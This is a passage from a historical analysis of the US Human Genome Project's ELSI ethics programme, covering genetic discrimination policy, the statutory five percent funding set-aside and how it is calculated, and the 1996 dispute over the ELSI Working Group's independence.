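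The Working Group acted much faster on employment. The Americans with Disabilities Act, signed in July 1990, bars employers from discriminating because of disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, had to write the detailed rules and had published a draft. The Working Group met with lawyers, geneticists and patient organizations at Los Alamos on April 29, 1991, and drew up its comments on the draft there.

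The NIH-DOE ELSI Working Group's *Genetic Discrimination and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (1991) began with healthy carriers. The group believed that the Act already covered people who had a severe genetic disease or were at increased risk of one. But an employer who paid for family health insurance might refuse to hire a carrier for fear that the carrier's children would need expensive treatment, and the EEOC's draft rules did not clearly forbid this. The Act protects people whom an employer "regards" as disabled, even if they are not. The group asked the EEOC to state that this included anyone whom an employer treated differently because of their genes.

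The group also saw a gap in the rules on medical examinations. Under the draft, an employer could make a job offer conditional on passing an examination, and could test for anything, as long as it withdrew the offer only for job-related reasons. But applicants had no right to know which tests a laboratory had run on their blood, what the results were, or why they had lost the offer. They could find out, if at all, only by filing a discrimination claim, and few would know they had grounds for one. The group wanted the EEOC to limit these examinations to conditions that affected a person's ability to do the job.

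Finally, employers could obtain genetic information without testing anyone. They often asked applicants to sign a release for their complete medical records, and company benefits offices saw the bills for employees' treatment. The group asked the EEOC to ban general releases and to begin work on rules for insurance claims. One suggestion was to identify employees on the bills by claim number instead of name.

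The EEOC replied to the Working Group but adopted none of these changes in its final rules. According to Juengst, the EEOC held that tests for carriers or for future risk did not identify an existing disability. Hanna still considered the Working Group's statement one of the best uses of what the programme had learned, because the group had taken a clear position and sent it directly to the decision-makers. She attributed the failure to the political compromise behind the Act, which made any amendment difficult.

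The EEOC partly reversed its position in March 1995. In new guidance on the meaning of "disability", it stated that the Act covered discrimination based on genetic information about illness, disease or other disorders. Its example, as summarized by NHGRI, was a person whose genetic test shows a predisposition to colon cancer. The Act protects that person if an employer regards them as disabled because of the test and discriminates for that reason. Juengst traces the change to the 1991 statement, which he says set off three years of argument among the EEOC, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department.

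Juengst overstates the outcome when he writes that the law now covered all genetic testing before employment. The guidance concerned the definition of disability, so it did not give applicants the limits on examinations and medical records that the Working Group had wanted. Its example was also about someone's own future illness, whereas the group's first concern had been carriers who would stay healthy. Philip Reilly, who had served on the insurance task force, told BioWorld that the guidance was good news, but that workers would still have to prove that their employer regarded them as disabled and had discriminated against them because of it. He added that the courts might not agree with the EEOC.

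### "A missed opportunity?"

None of this work had produced a result when a House committee held a hearing on the programme in October 1991. Representative Bob Wise asked Bernadine Healy, the director of NIH, what would happen if an ELSI researcher came up with a valuable idea for a law. Healy said the research was public and Congress was free to read it. A formal proposal, she said, would have to go to the health secretary and then, if appropriate, to the White House. As far as she knew, this had not yet happened.

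In a report published in April 1992, the House committee found that neither NIH nor the Department of Energy had set a clear timetable, goal or priorities for its ELSI work. It considered the programmes well designed to support research and education, but found that "no existing policy process" turned the results into recommendations. It also thought the Working Group too narrow to make policy, because it did not include the people a policy would affect. The committee recommended a federally chartered advisory commission as the remedy (*House Report Recommends Policy Commission for U.S. Human Genome Project*, Human Genome News, 1992).

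Hanna developed the same criticisms at greater length, questioning in her title whether the programme was a missed opportunity. The programme's researchers published mostly in academic journals and books, which few policymakers read. One grantee planned to reach the public by relying on "a general audience of intelligent readers". The programme's staff could have summarized the findings for officials but were too busy administering grants. Hanna recommended regular, readable reports, a research staff and a larger, more varied Working Group. Disability and patient organizations had repeatedly asked for seats, and the group had responded by inviting guests to its meetings.

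Hanna also gave patents as an example of what a narrow group could overlook. The Working Group had included them in its nine topics but not in its later priorities, partly because members assumed that other staff at the genome institute were dealing with commercial questions. A bitter dispute between Watson and Healy over patents on gene fragments then contributed to Watson's resignation in 1992. This was the first major policy conflict that the genome project caused, but she found only one directly relevant grant, $100,000 for a study of links between universities and industry.

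### Juengst's defence of open competition

Juengst thought the critics were judging the programme against the wrong model. He observed that many of them wanted Congress to create a new national bioethics commission, and part of their case was that no existing body could do the job. He preferred to call the programme an "un-commission". It paid many independent people to follow genetics for years, and they could take their findings to whichever doctors, officials or journalists might use them.

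His best example was an issue that appeared on none of the Working Group's lists. To find disease genes, scientists study large families, and the federal rules on human research left many of the resulting questions unanswered, such as whether a scientist could ask one relative to recruit another or publish a family tree that neighbours might recognize. Scientists and members of patient groups brought up these problems at an ELSI conference in February 1991. At another meeting the next year, it emerged that research teams had each invented their own answers and strongly disagreed about them.

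The genome institute and NIH's office for the protection of research subjects then brought geneticists and ELSI grantees together in October 1992. Within about a year, the office had added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it supplied to every institutional review board, the local committees that approve research on people. An alliance of patient groups rewrote the advice as questions for families to ask and sent them to about 200 organizations. Nobody had planned this sequence, and Juengst argued that a commission with a fixed agenda would probably have missed the problem.

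He also thought that grantees were freer than commissioners. A commission depends on the politicians who appoint it, and several recent ones had ended in frustration. Researchers with grants could choose their own questions, and some used the money to study the genome project itself. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner first studied the project's effect on small laboratories and later wrote about how its leaders set priorities, including those of the ELSI Program. One geneticist told a review meeting that no other federal science programme "feeds the dogs that bite it". The freedom had limits. NIH once cancelled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, then reinstated it. Juengst took the national controversy over the cancellation as a sign that peer review usually protected researchers well.

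The family research guidelines are good evidence for his view, and Hanna praised them too. But NIH already had authority over how scientists treated their research subjects, so it could act on the advice itself. Medical societies also wanted guidance on cystic fibrosis, and they used it when it came. The programme had much less success with employers and insurers, where a regulator and Congress made the decisions and neither had to respond to the researchers' findings. Juengst conceded that the programme had no authority to make public policy. He argued that lasting reforms first need a body of knowledge and a community of informed people. That may be true, but it gave Congress no way to tell after five years whether the money was well spent.

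Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, was closer to the critics' view. He had helped search for a breast cancer gene and felt personally responsible for the discrimination that thousands of women might face as a result. At a Working Group meeting in December 1993, he argued that the group should become a more effective policymaking body. He gave it two professional staff, paid from the budget of his own new laboratories rather than the ELSI grants, and added clinicians, genome scientists and members of the public. The enlarged group soon started a second task force, on commercial genetic tests.

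Juengst, who had by then left NIH for a university, considered this a mistake. He reported that plans for graduate training in the field had stalled and that the programme's staff had to argue longer and harder for historical and philosophical projects, even after reviewers had approved them.

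## 1991 to 1993: five percent becomes law, and how it is counted

By the time Collins made these changes, he could no longer cut the ELSI Program's share of the budget, because Congress had turned Watson's promise into a legal minimum of five percent in June 1993.

### From three percent to five

The genome institute reached five percent before the law required it. NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, an official account of the years 1990 to 1995, puts the share at 3 percent in fiscal year 1990, 4.7 percent in 1991 and an average of 5.1 percent from 1992 to 1995. Dolan and colleagues say the share reached five percent in 1991, which is true only if 4.7 is rounded up. The genome budget was growing too, so the programme's funding roughly tripled in two years, from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $5 million in 1992.

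The Department of Energy kept its ethics share at three percent, which came to $2 million in 1992, according to *ELSI*, a short description of the two programmes. These figures imply that the two agencies together spent about four percent of the American genome budget on ethics.

In 1989 Gore had asked the department for a commitment comparable to NIH's, which at the time meant three percent. When NIH raised its share, the department did not follow, and the 1993 law did not require it to. In 1997 the two agencies set up the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group (ERPEG), an advisory group, to review their grants. ERPEG's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) reports that by the end of fiscal 1999 the genome institute had spent more than $58 million on its ELSI program and the department about $18.2 million.

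The department closed its programme when the first genome sequence was complete, as Boyer and McEwen write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. The NIH programme outlived the project. This is some evidence that writing a share into law helps it last, but funding could also explain the difference. The department had promised a share of its Human Genome Project money, which ended, whereas NIH had a permanent genome institute with its own budget.

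Watson suggested that the share could reach ten percent by 1996. Hanna cites a 1991 House hearing for this, while another report dates it to 1992. Watson may have repeated the suggestion, or one of the dates may be wrong. In 1995 ten percent would have meant about $12 million instead of the $6.3 million the programme received. But Watson resigned in 1992, and Congress adopted the five percent that the institute had already reached. The law lets the institute spend more, but it has barely done so in the years for which percentages are available.

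### What Congress wrote

The new minimum was a small part of the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993, a long law that covered most of NIH's work and ended a moratorium on research into transplanting fetal tissue. The House approved the final text on May 25 by 290 votes to 130, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 171* (1993), and it became law on June 10. Members voted on the whole package, so the margin doesn't measure their support for ethics research.

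The current text of *42 U.S.C. § 285s*, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives the genome institute one general purpose, to characterize the structure and function of the human genome, and lists six activities that this includes. The sixth is to assess and fund "proposals to address the ethical and legal issues" that the genome project raises. Each year the director must make at least five percent of the money for the general purpose available for this sixth activity.

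The word "social" does not appear in the law, although people at the institute tend to add it. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, puts it inside quotation marks, as if quoting the law. The omission seems to have made no practical difference. The institute has always paid for social research, and a survey of how patients react to a test result can usually pass as a study of an ethical issue.

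Congress did name patents, the subject of Watson's quarrel with Healy, but research on them was slow to follow. Boyer and McEwen describe years of attempts to address gene patents systematically, including a call for applications in 2005.

The reference to "proposals" has had more effect, because it ties the money to people who apply for it, which in practice means researchers seeking grants. In 1992 a House committee had complained that the grants had no route into policy and had asked for a commission, but Congress guaranteed the grants instead. The section does not define an ethical or legal issue, require a yearly report on the spending, or require any official to respond to what the researchers find.

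The five percent requirement is still in force, almost unchanged. The official edition on govinfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, records only changes of name and numbering, which Congress made in 2007. The text still refers to "the genome project", which ended in 2003. On a very narrow reading, the money has had nothing to study since then, but the institute applies the requirement to genomics in general.

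### The exception for a shortage of good proposals

The five percent minimum does not apply in a year when the director certifies to one committee in each chamber of Congress that too few proposals meet the legal requirements for review. Those requirements cover assessment by outside experts and, for research on people, review by an ethics board.

This clause addresses one of the complaints about fixed shares. Boyer and McEwen recall that some genome scientists regarded the set-aside as a "welfare program" for bioethicists, and a rigid percentage could indeed force an agency to fund bad work to reach its number. The exception lets the institute spend less than the required share, but the director has to tell Congress.

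The five percent minimum covers ethical and legal issues, but the exception mentions only ethical ones. It is unclear how much of the five percent the director would still have to spend in a year with too few good ethics proposals but plenty of good legal ones.

No certification has come to light, and the number of applications makes it unlikely that any director needed one. NHGRI counted just over 20 in the first year and an average of 75 a year after that, and could fund only 20 to 25 percent of those it accepted for review. It was therefore rejecting at least three-quarters of the applications it reviewed in the period when a new field was most likely to run short of them. This doesn't prove that there were enough good proposals, because a low success rate can also mean that most were poor. But the institute was reporting an average of slightly over five percent at the time, and had little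 reason to ask for an exemption.

### Five percent of what?

The law takes the percentage "of the amounts appropriated to carry out subsection (a)", which contains the general purpose and its six activities. This most naturally means all, or nearly all, of what Congress gives the institute each year, but the institute uses a smaller base. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, a guide for applicants, describes the congressional mandate as at least five percent of the "extramural program budget", which excludes the institute's own laboratories and its administrative costs.

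The institute has met the five percent floor when ELSI funding is measured against the smaller base, its extramural budget. According to Dolan and colleagues, that budget rose from $391 million in 2018 to $437 million in 2021, while ELSI funding rose from $21 million to $23 million. The share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 percent. But NHGRI's *Congressional Justification FY 2025*, its budget request to Congress, lists the institute's full 2021 appropriation as $614.2 million. ELSI funding was 3.7 percent of that. Five percent would have been $30.7 million, or $7.7 million more for ethics that year.

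More detailed figures exist for 2023, when the set-aside was $23.53 million.

| Base in fiscal 2023 | Size of base | ELSI share | Five percent of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extramural research | $481.3 million | 4.9% | $24.1 million |
| Extramural research and the institute's own laboratories | $616.0 million | 3.8% | $30.8 million |
| Whole appropriation | $660.5 million | 3.6% | $33.0 million |

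Even the smallest of these bases gives slightly less than five percent, so the institute must be leaving out something else or using a different extramural total. If it also leaves out the $17.7 million in research awards to small businesses, the share would be 5.1 percent, but this is only a guess.

The institute appears not to have published a reason for its choice. The practice may be older than the law. The programme received $1.57 million in 1990, about 2.6 percent of NIH's genome budget that year, so Watson's office was probably already calculating its three percent from a sum smaller than the full budget.

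A lawyer for the institute could still argue that its own laboratories operate under section 301, which gives the government a general power to conduct medical research, and so fall outside the base. Congress does not appropriate a separate sum for subsection (a). The wording that NHGRI proposed for 2025 provides money for human genome research under both section 301 and the part of the law that contains subsection (a), and running a laboratory is not one of the six listed activities. But laboratory work plainly helps to characterize the human genome, which is the general purpose. The argument is weaker still for administrative costs, because planning research and reviewing proposals are on the list.

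The institute could also try to close the gap by counting more of its spending as ELSI. Its budget has a line called "Genomics and Society", which came to $34.4 million in 2023, or 5.2 percent of the appropriation. But that line includes work by the institute's own staff, and the law reserves the set-aside for reviewing and funding proposals.

This is not enough to call the institute's method unlawful. Congress did not change the base when it amended the section in 2007, and there is no sign that it has ever objected to the method. But the institute calculates its reported five percent from a different sum than the one the law most naturally describes, and the ELSI grants have recently received less than four percent of the institute's money.

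### The sums from 1990 to 2023

The institute's guide for applicants gives the first and last figures in this series. The others come from the programme descriptions and reviews already cited.

| Fiscal year | ELSI funding at the genome institute |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million |
| 1992 | about $5 million |
| 1995 | $6.3 million |
| 2013 | $18 million |
| 2016 | $18.9 million |
| 2020 | about $22 million |
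| 2023 | $23.53 million |

By fiscal 2013 the programme had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects, according to Benowitz. Its yearly funding grew fifteenfold between 1990 and 2023, or about sixfold after inflation. All of the real growth came before 2013, since yearly funding and consumer prices both rose by about 31 percent over the next ten years.

While the parent budget was growing, its fixed percentage meant the ELSI Program did not have to argue for each increase. When the budget is flat, a fixed share brings no increase and loses value to inflation every year. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026) puts the institute's 2026 appropriation at $663.2 million, the same as the provisional figure for 2024. The White House has asked for $620 million for 2027, after proposing a year earlier to merge the institute into another part of NIH. If Congress approved that amount and the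 cut fell evenly, the ELSI Program would lose about $1.5 million.

The ethics minimum can fall while the total budget rises. For 2025, NHGRI requested $3.2 million more than it had received in 2023, but planned to spend more on its own laboratories and administration and $5.8 million less on extramural research. That plan would have lowered the ethics minimum by $290,000 if the minimum were calculated from the extramural budget, but raised it by about $158,000 if it were calculated from the whole appropriation.

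The formula does not account for how much ethical work there is to do. The cost of reading a genome fell enormously over these decades, so the same research budget could produce far more genetic information about far more people, but this did not increase the ethics share.

### What counts, and who decides

The law does not define an ethical or legal issue, so the institute has had to work out a definition through its grants, and in some ways it has interpreted the category generously. In 2023, according to NHGRI, about $13.8 million, or 60 percent of the set-aside, went to research projects that applicants designed themselves. Another $2.6 million paid for training. About $5 million went to projects the institute initiated, including specialized research centres, a website for the field and a regular conference. ELSI research inside larger genome projects received only $700,000 of the set-aside.

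In the 1990s the programme also paid for public education. The portfolio that ERPEG reviewed included school curricula, television series and an online bibliography of bioethics. Such projects may be worthwhile, but teaching people genetics does not produce new knowledge about its consequences. A percentage of spending does not distinguish between public education and research into those consequences.

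The limits on subject matter have been less settled. ERPEG advised the two agencies to keep to issues directly related to genetics and avoid human cloning and stem cell research. The early programme helped fund a National Research Council study of DNA evidence in criminal cases. Yet decades later, Boyer and McEwen were still asking whether forensic and immigration uses of DNA testing belonged in its remit, or whether everything it funded should have some medical relevance.

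The set-aside also leaves out some of the institute's spending on ethics, so the total is higher than the official share. In 1995 the institute opened an office to analyse policy and legislation, and in 1996 another to conduct ethics research and advise its own scientists. ERPEG treated both as separate from the grant programme. The share therefore does not measure how much the institute does to turn research into policy.

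Outside reviewers judge the applications, but the institute's staff write the calls for applications, and the institute chooses the budget base for the percentage, classifies the grants and publishes the result. The law does not provide for an outside audit of the count. The early count also left out research results. ERPEG found in 2000 that neither agency had an effective way to track what researchers produced after a grant ended, which is when most of them publish.

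The two agencies paid for the Working Group from their administrative budgets. The group had no claim on the five percent, so the law that protected the grants did not protect it.

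## 1995 to 2000: the dispute over independence and the end of the Working Group

Less than three years after Congress protected the ethics grants, the chair of the Working Group resigned, accusing the genome institute of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. By the end of 1997 the group no longer existed, though the grants continued to grow.

### The vetoed anthology

Lori Andrews succeeded Nancy Wexler as chair in 1995, when Wexler's five-year term ended, and at first she worked closely with Francis Collins. In July the Working Group met with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a partnership of officials, researchers and patient advocates, to discuss genetic discrimination by health insurers. The two bodies then drew up recommendations for lawmakers. According to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research's *Summary of Meeting* (1995), Andrews and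 Collins explained the recommendations in an article for *Science*, written with the lawyer Karen Rothenberg and with Kathy Hudson, who coordinated policy at the institute.

The recommendations would have barred health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, from asking for it, and from releasing it without written permission. In 1993 the group's insurance task force had advised against giving genetic information special protection. The group now asked for such protection, probably because the broader reform the task force wanted had failed with the Clinton health bill. Collins told the council it was time for legislation and encouraged its members to endorse the text.

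This way of working gave the group a quick route to Congress, but it left Andrews little independence from the institute's director, whom she advised. She was writing policy with him and his policy staff, and she had no budget of her own to draw on if they disagreed.

They disagreed within months. Early in 1996, Collins vetoed the Working Group's planned anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence and temperament. Dolan and colleagues report that Andrews resigned in protest that February, citing the institute's interference in the group's spending and position statements. She also objected that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a voting member, a genome scientist whom the group had neither nominated nor voted for.

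Collins denied that he had prevented the group from expressing its opinions, and some evidence supports him. The sociologist Troy Duster, then the group's vice chair, reported on its work to the council on February 5 and 6, 1996. According to the council's *Summary of Meeting*, the group had sent 19 publications a statement about *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence that had revived an old quarrel about heredity and race. *Science* had printed part of the statement as a letter. So the group had just spoken in public on one of the most contentious subjects in behavioural genetics. But a statement takes little work, whereas an anthology needs editors, contributors and money, so a director can block an anthology without forbidding anyone to speak. Andrews's complaint about the position statements is harder to check, because pressure on a draft seldom leaves a public record.

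A smaller exchange at the same council meeting suggests how much weight the group's advice carried. The institute did not accept applications for graduate training programmes in ELSI, and its staff asked whether it should. Duster thought so, but many council members preferred to spend the limited money on teaching genetics to health professionals, and others wanted to hear from the Working Group first. The council agreed to ask for the group's comments while telling it that the council did not encourage such training.

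### "What about 50:50?"

Duster became acting chair and urged the institute to make the group autonomous. He also attacked the division of the budget, which gave 95 percent to mapping and sequencing and 5 percent to the social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" He found the division "particularly absurd" because genetics was producing ways to predict disease much faster than ways to treat it, a growing gap he called "a time-bomb".

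Collins conceded that there were "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". This correctly described the group's legal position, but Duster knew that position and was asking the agencies to change it.

He probably meant 50:50 as a provocation rather than a budget. The ELSI Program received $6.3 million in 1995, so half of the same base would have been roughly $60 million. The program funded 16.4 percent of its applications that year, according to the council's *Summary of Meeting* for May 1996. Funding every application at the same average cost would have taken about $38 million. The field was not yet large enough to use half the budget, though more money would presumably have attracted more applicants.

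A bigger share would not have settled the dispute with Collins, because the extra money would have gone to grants, which the Working Group did not control. Even with ten times as much grant money, Andrews would have needed the director's agreement to produce the anthology. The group seems to have understood this. In May, Duster told the council that an evaluation of the group should consider, among other things, its budget authority, its reporting arrangements and the allocation of resources.

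### The evaluation of 1996

The evaluation had begun three weeks earlier, on April 30, when Collins and Ari Patrinos, who oversaw the genome programme at the Department of Energy, appointed a committee to examine the Working Group and recommend what should happen to it. Andrews suspected that the evaluation was an investigation into her resignation. Elke Jordan, the institute's deputy director, told the council that it had been under discussion before Andrews left. Jordan had an interest in saying so, but there was also an administrative reason for a review, because the Working Group was the only one left of several that the project had set up in its early years. The others, on subjects such as mapping and sequencing, had finished their work or handed it to the institute's staff.

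The committee had 11 members. Its two chairs were the geneticist M. Anne Spence, who sat on the institute's advisory council, and the law professor Mark Rothstein, whom the Department of Energy's advisers chose. The chairs then picked the rest, including Kenneth Shine, president of the Institute of Medicine, and the genome scientist Maynard Olson. They also picked Stephen Hilgartner, the sociologist who had used ELSI money to study how the project's leaders set their priorities, which suggests that the director was not seeking a compliant panel.

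Committee members collected documents from both agencies and interviewed past and present officials, people who had served on the Working Group, and outside experts. They also invited written comments and held a public hearing, scheduled for three hours on October 23 near Chicago (Federal Register, *Notice of Meeting*, 1996). An official of the genome institute served as the committee's secretary, but the members did the interviewing and drafting themselves. They delivered their findings in December, and these are still available on the institute's website as NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*.

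The committee's main task was to decide what work ethics advisers should do in future and how to organize it. It did not have to rule on whether Collins had been right to veto the anthology, and it did not address the question.

The committee found the Working Group's mandate so broad that it confused the people involved. The group had taken up large questions of public policy but had given less advice about the research grants than it might have. The committee also reported "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, its conflicts with the institute's policy staff, and the failure of institute staff to share essential information.

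On the last of these, people disagreed strongly about whether the staff had told the group enough about the grants. The committee thought it "not necessary to resolve that issue" and asked only for an open, unfiltered flow of information in future. This was a weak response to a serious complaint, because advisers cannot judge grants they know little about, and the committee left the group's successors just as dependent on what the staff chose to show them.

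The committee was firmer that the group did not belong in the genome institute, which existed to map and sequence DNA and was a poor base for writing policy on medical records, health insurance or hiring. The Working Group's task force on genetic testing was an extreme case, because it was trying to work out national rules for laboratories and doctors while ranking, in both agencies, as a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory committee.

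The committee wanted the research, however, to stay inside the genome project so that it would keep a realistic connection to the science. It also described "independent, critical assessment" as part of the social bargain behind the project, but conceded that no body inside the federal government could be totally independent in judging federal research.

It recommended dividing the Working Group's duties among three bodies:

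- a committee of no more than 12 experts, advising the two agencies on their ELSI grants
- a process, set up by the director of NIH, for coordinating work on research ethics across all of its institutes
- a federally chartered committee of 15 to 18 members in the office of the health secretary, advising on public policy

The last of these would have given policy advisers much of the independence that Duster wanted. Unlike the Working Group, a chartered committee has a standing legal existence, and this one would have reported to an official who outranked the director of NIH. The committee also asked for it to have a budget and staff suited to its role.

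### Starting from scratch

Duster supported the plan. He was also a member of the advisory council, and in February 1997 he brought it a paper from the Working Group's executive committee endorsing all three recommendations. He said the new committees would have to start from scratch, and that the group's members were prepared to resign to make this possible. He also wanted some "vertical integration" between the three layers, so that people working on grants and on policy would stay in contact. Duster seconded the motion to endorse the recommendations, and the council passed it unanimously, according to its *Summary of Meeting* for February 1997.

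The remaining members did resign, expecting the new structure to follow. Some of their work was nearly complete. Their recommendations on employment discrimination, developed with the breast cancer group, appeared in *Science* in March, and the task force on genetic testing presented its conclusions in May. But a statement on consent for research with stored tissue, which Duster had expected to publish in the summer of 1996, was still in preparation in February.

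The institute created the committee on grants first because it could do so without anyone else's help. The committee, ERPEG, later reviewed the two agencies' grants. It first met on September 10, 1997, chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters. The council's *Summary of Meeting* for May 1997 describes a plan for nine members, including one from the general public. The ELSI Program, whose grants the committee was to evaluate, would supply its staff. Some council members pointed out that it was not a policy committee. Spence thought its critics would need reassurance that it could evaluate the research meaningfully and that public input mattered.

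ERPEG lasted until January 2000 and recommended that the two agencies set up another joint group, but they did not. The genome institute instead formed the ELSI Research Advisors, which served from 2000 to 2012, and then the Genomics and Society Working Group, which was still advising it when Dolan and colleagues wrote in 2022. These groups have helped the institute's council review grants and plan new ones, but none has had the original ELSI Working Group's freedom to set up a task force and address Congress or a regulator directly.

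### Policy advice moves to the health department

The coordinating committee for the rest of NIH was also set up quickly. Dolan and colleagues say Collins created it in July 1997, but the council's *Summary of Meeting* for September 1997 credits Harold Varmus, the NIH director, whom the evaluators had asked to create it. At that point the health department was still considering the third recommendation.

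In June 1998, 18 months after the evaluation, the health secretary chartered the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing. The testing task force had also asked for a committee at this level. Until then, the closest thing to a national policy body for genetics was the National Bioethics Advisory Commission. President Clinton had named its members in July 1996, and its mandate included the use of genetic information. But the president could change the commission's agenda, and in February 1997, after the news of Dolly, a cloned sheep, Clinton gave it 90 days to report on cloning.

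In 2002 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society, which had a wider remit, replaced the committee on genetic testing. Its job was to advise the health department and other agencies on the medical, ethical, legal and social issues raised by human genetics, which was close to what the Working Group had tried to do. It had more standing than the Working Group but was less independent of NIH than the evaluators had intended, because it operated from NIH's Office of Science Policy. Dolan and colleagues judge that few of the bodies that took over policy advice were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

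Separating policy from research also caused problems. In 2005 the ELSI Research Advisors complained in their *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* that none of the policy committees knew the whole body of ELSI research well enough to pass it on consistently to policymakers, or could tell researchers what data policymakers needed. The advisers were also arguing for large research centres that would do some of this translation themselves, but the problem they described was predictable, and Duster had asked for contact between the layers to prevent it.

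The secretary's committee closed in 2011. It and its predecessor had advised on genetics policy at the health department level for about 13 years. Dolan and colleagues list no successor at that level, only a working group that advises the genome institute and a committee that advises NIH's director on emerging technologies generally. Standing advice on the social side of genetics had returned to the agency that funds the science, where the evaluators had found it in 1996.

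### Removing a critic or moving the work

Andrews suggested in her 1999 book that the evaluation was meant to curtail the Working Group's independence. The timing supports her, since Collins appointed the evaluators less than three months after Andrews resigned. The result does too, since the institute replaced a group that could issue its own policy statements with one that reviewed grants. The institute kept its own policy office, which had been a party to the conflicts the evaluators noted. In 2003 the ELSI Research Advisors proposed that researchers produce knowledge and that the director's staff in this office convey it to policymakers.

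The evidence that Collins planned all this is weak. The House committee of 1992 and Hanna had already argued that the Working Group was badly placed to make policy, and Collins had tried to strengthen it in 1993. The evaluation also recommended a committee under the health secretary, which would be odd if Collins had rigged it, because he would have found that committee harder to control than the Working Group.

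The institute also let the group continue while the evaluators worked. In July 1996, the federal health department (DHHS) cited the group's insurance recommendations in testimony to Congress. In September, Collins credited the group, among others, with keeping genetic information from being used to deny people coverage under a new health insurance law, according to the council's *Summary of Meeting* for that month. The next month, the group held its workshop on employment discrimination.

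Boyer and McEwen give the more favourable account in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, where they describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. They say the project's leaders had grown frustrated at how slowly anyone was dealing with the policy questions, and came to see that neither the Working Group nor the grant programme was in a position to do it. Boyer worked at the institute in 1996 and helped to draft the plan for ERPEG, so she is not a neutral witness, and "routine" understates a review that began in the middle of a public row. But their diagnosis matches what outside critics had been saying for years, and Duster accepted the remedy even though he had more reason than most to suspect the institute.

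But he had accepted a set of three connected committees. The group's members gave up their seats before the policy committee existed, and they could not insist on it afterward. The institute had the narrow committee running within seven months of the council's vote. The policy committee took 16 months, at first covered only genetic tests, and depended on each health secretary's willingness to keep or replace it.

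There was a real case for moving the policy work, and Collins probably didn't invent it to get rid of a critic. But he did lose a critic, and the replacement that might have been as troublesome to the institute was not guaranteed to last.

### What the percentage protected

At least five separate powers were at stake in the dispute, though people on both sides talked about them as a single thing, which they called independence or autonomy. The Working Group and the researchers with grants were in very different positions on each power.

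| Control over | Working Group | Researchers with ELSI grants | Did the five percent protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Expenses came from the agencies' administrative budgets | The law guaranteed a total; reviewers and the institute decided who got it | Only the total for grants |
| Agenda | Chose topics, but could not fund its own projects | Chose their own questions, sometimes within calls written by staff | No |
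| Membership | Served at the director's pleasure; Collins added a voting member | Picked their own teams; NIH picked the reviewers | No |
| Publication | Issued statements, but Collins stopped the anthology | Published as university scholars | No |
| Staff | Relied on people the institute assigned | Hired their own | No |

The percentage protected only ELSI's funding, but it protected that well. In September 1997, after the Working Group had ended, the institute's planners set out their spending for the coming years and listed the five percent for ELSI among their existing commitments, along with sequencing the human and fruit fly genomes. The House had proposed raising the institute's budget by 12.1 percent and the Senate by 15.8 percent, and either increase would also have raised the ethics minimum.

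The grantees' freedom to choose questions and publish answers came from their university jobs and from outside review. The set-aside percentage neither added to this freedom nor removed their main worry. In 2005 the ELSI Research Advisors reported that researchers still asked how critical they could be when the people responsible for the success of genome research also oversaw their funding.

When the House committee called for an advisory commission in 1992, it suggested funding the commission with part of the ELSI grant money. That would have given a policy body some of the same security, because the commission would have had a claim on the protected five percent and a director could not have cut off its money. It would still have needed rules on who appointed its members, who hired its staff and who could stop it from publishing, because Collins had been able to overrule the Working Group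 without cutting off its funds.

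## 1996 to 2013: what the research changed in law, medicine and science

The guaranteed money kept researchers at work, but that does not show their work mattered to anyone outside the field. The genome institute and its grantees say the research helped bring about two federal laws, a Supreme Court ruling and several changes in how scientists and doctors handle people's DNA. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

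### What the money bought

The fullest account of the first decade is the 2000 review by ERPEG, the group that advised the genome institute and the Department of Energy on ELSI grants. By the end of fiscal 1999 the two agencies had together spent about $76 million on more than 285 projects and conferences. The grantees had produced about 625 articles, books, broadcasts, websites, museum exhibits and school courses, roughly one for every $122,000. That average is a poor measure of value for money because it counts a newsletter and a book equally.

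The institute had funded 70 research projects on bringing genetics into medical care, more than on any other subject. Most of this work concerned cystic fibrosis or inherited cancer. ERPEG thought these practical studies were the programme's best, but it found little research on other diseases, behavioural genetics or the commercial side of genome research. Few grantees were economists, anthropologists or moral philosophers, and very few project leaders came from racial or ethnic minorities.

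ERPEG blamed this partly on NIH's standard research form, which applicants to the institute had to use and which suited a large survey better than a philosopher working alone. ERPEG suggested a short application for grants of less than $50,000 a year. The institute adopted this, but small grants never reached 5 percent of the programme's spending through 2005, according to figures from the ELSI Research Advisors, who succeeded ERPEG.

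About 30 percent of the projects were in education. One sent free teaching materials to more than 30,000 biology teachers, and another produced a radio series that ran on over 140 stations. But none of the education projects adequately tested whether people had learned from it, so ERPEG could not tell what effect they had. The institute later stopped inviting applications for education grants, on its advisers' recommendation, to leave more money for research.

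The programme's staff also counted how often other researchers had cited the publications that ERPEG discussed. Thirteen of the publications had at least 25 citations. The two most cited were a 1997 article on medical care for people with an inherited risk of breast cancer, with 142 citations, and a 1992 study of genetic discrimination, with 138. These counts are respectable for a young field, but a citation shows only that another scholar mentioned the article.

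By fiscal 2013 the institute had funded more than 480 projects. Jean McEwen, one of the programme's directors, told Benowitz that ELSI had "made its greatest mark to date" on how scientists conduct genomic research, because genomics had only recently begun to reach patients. Her claim is more modest and better supported than the claim that ELSI deserves credit for federal laws.

### The 1996 health insurance law

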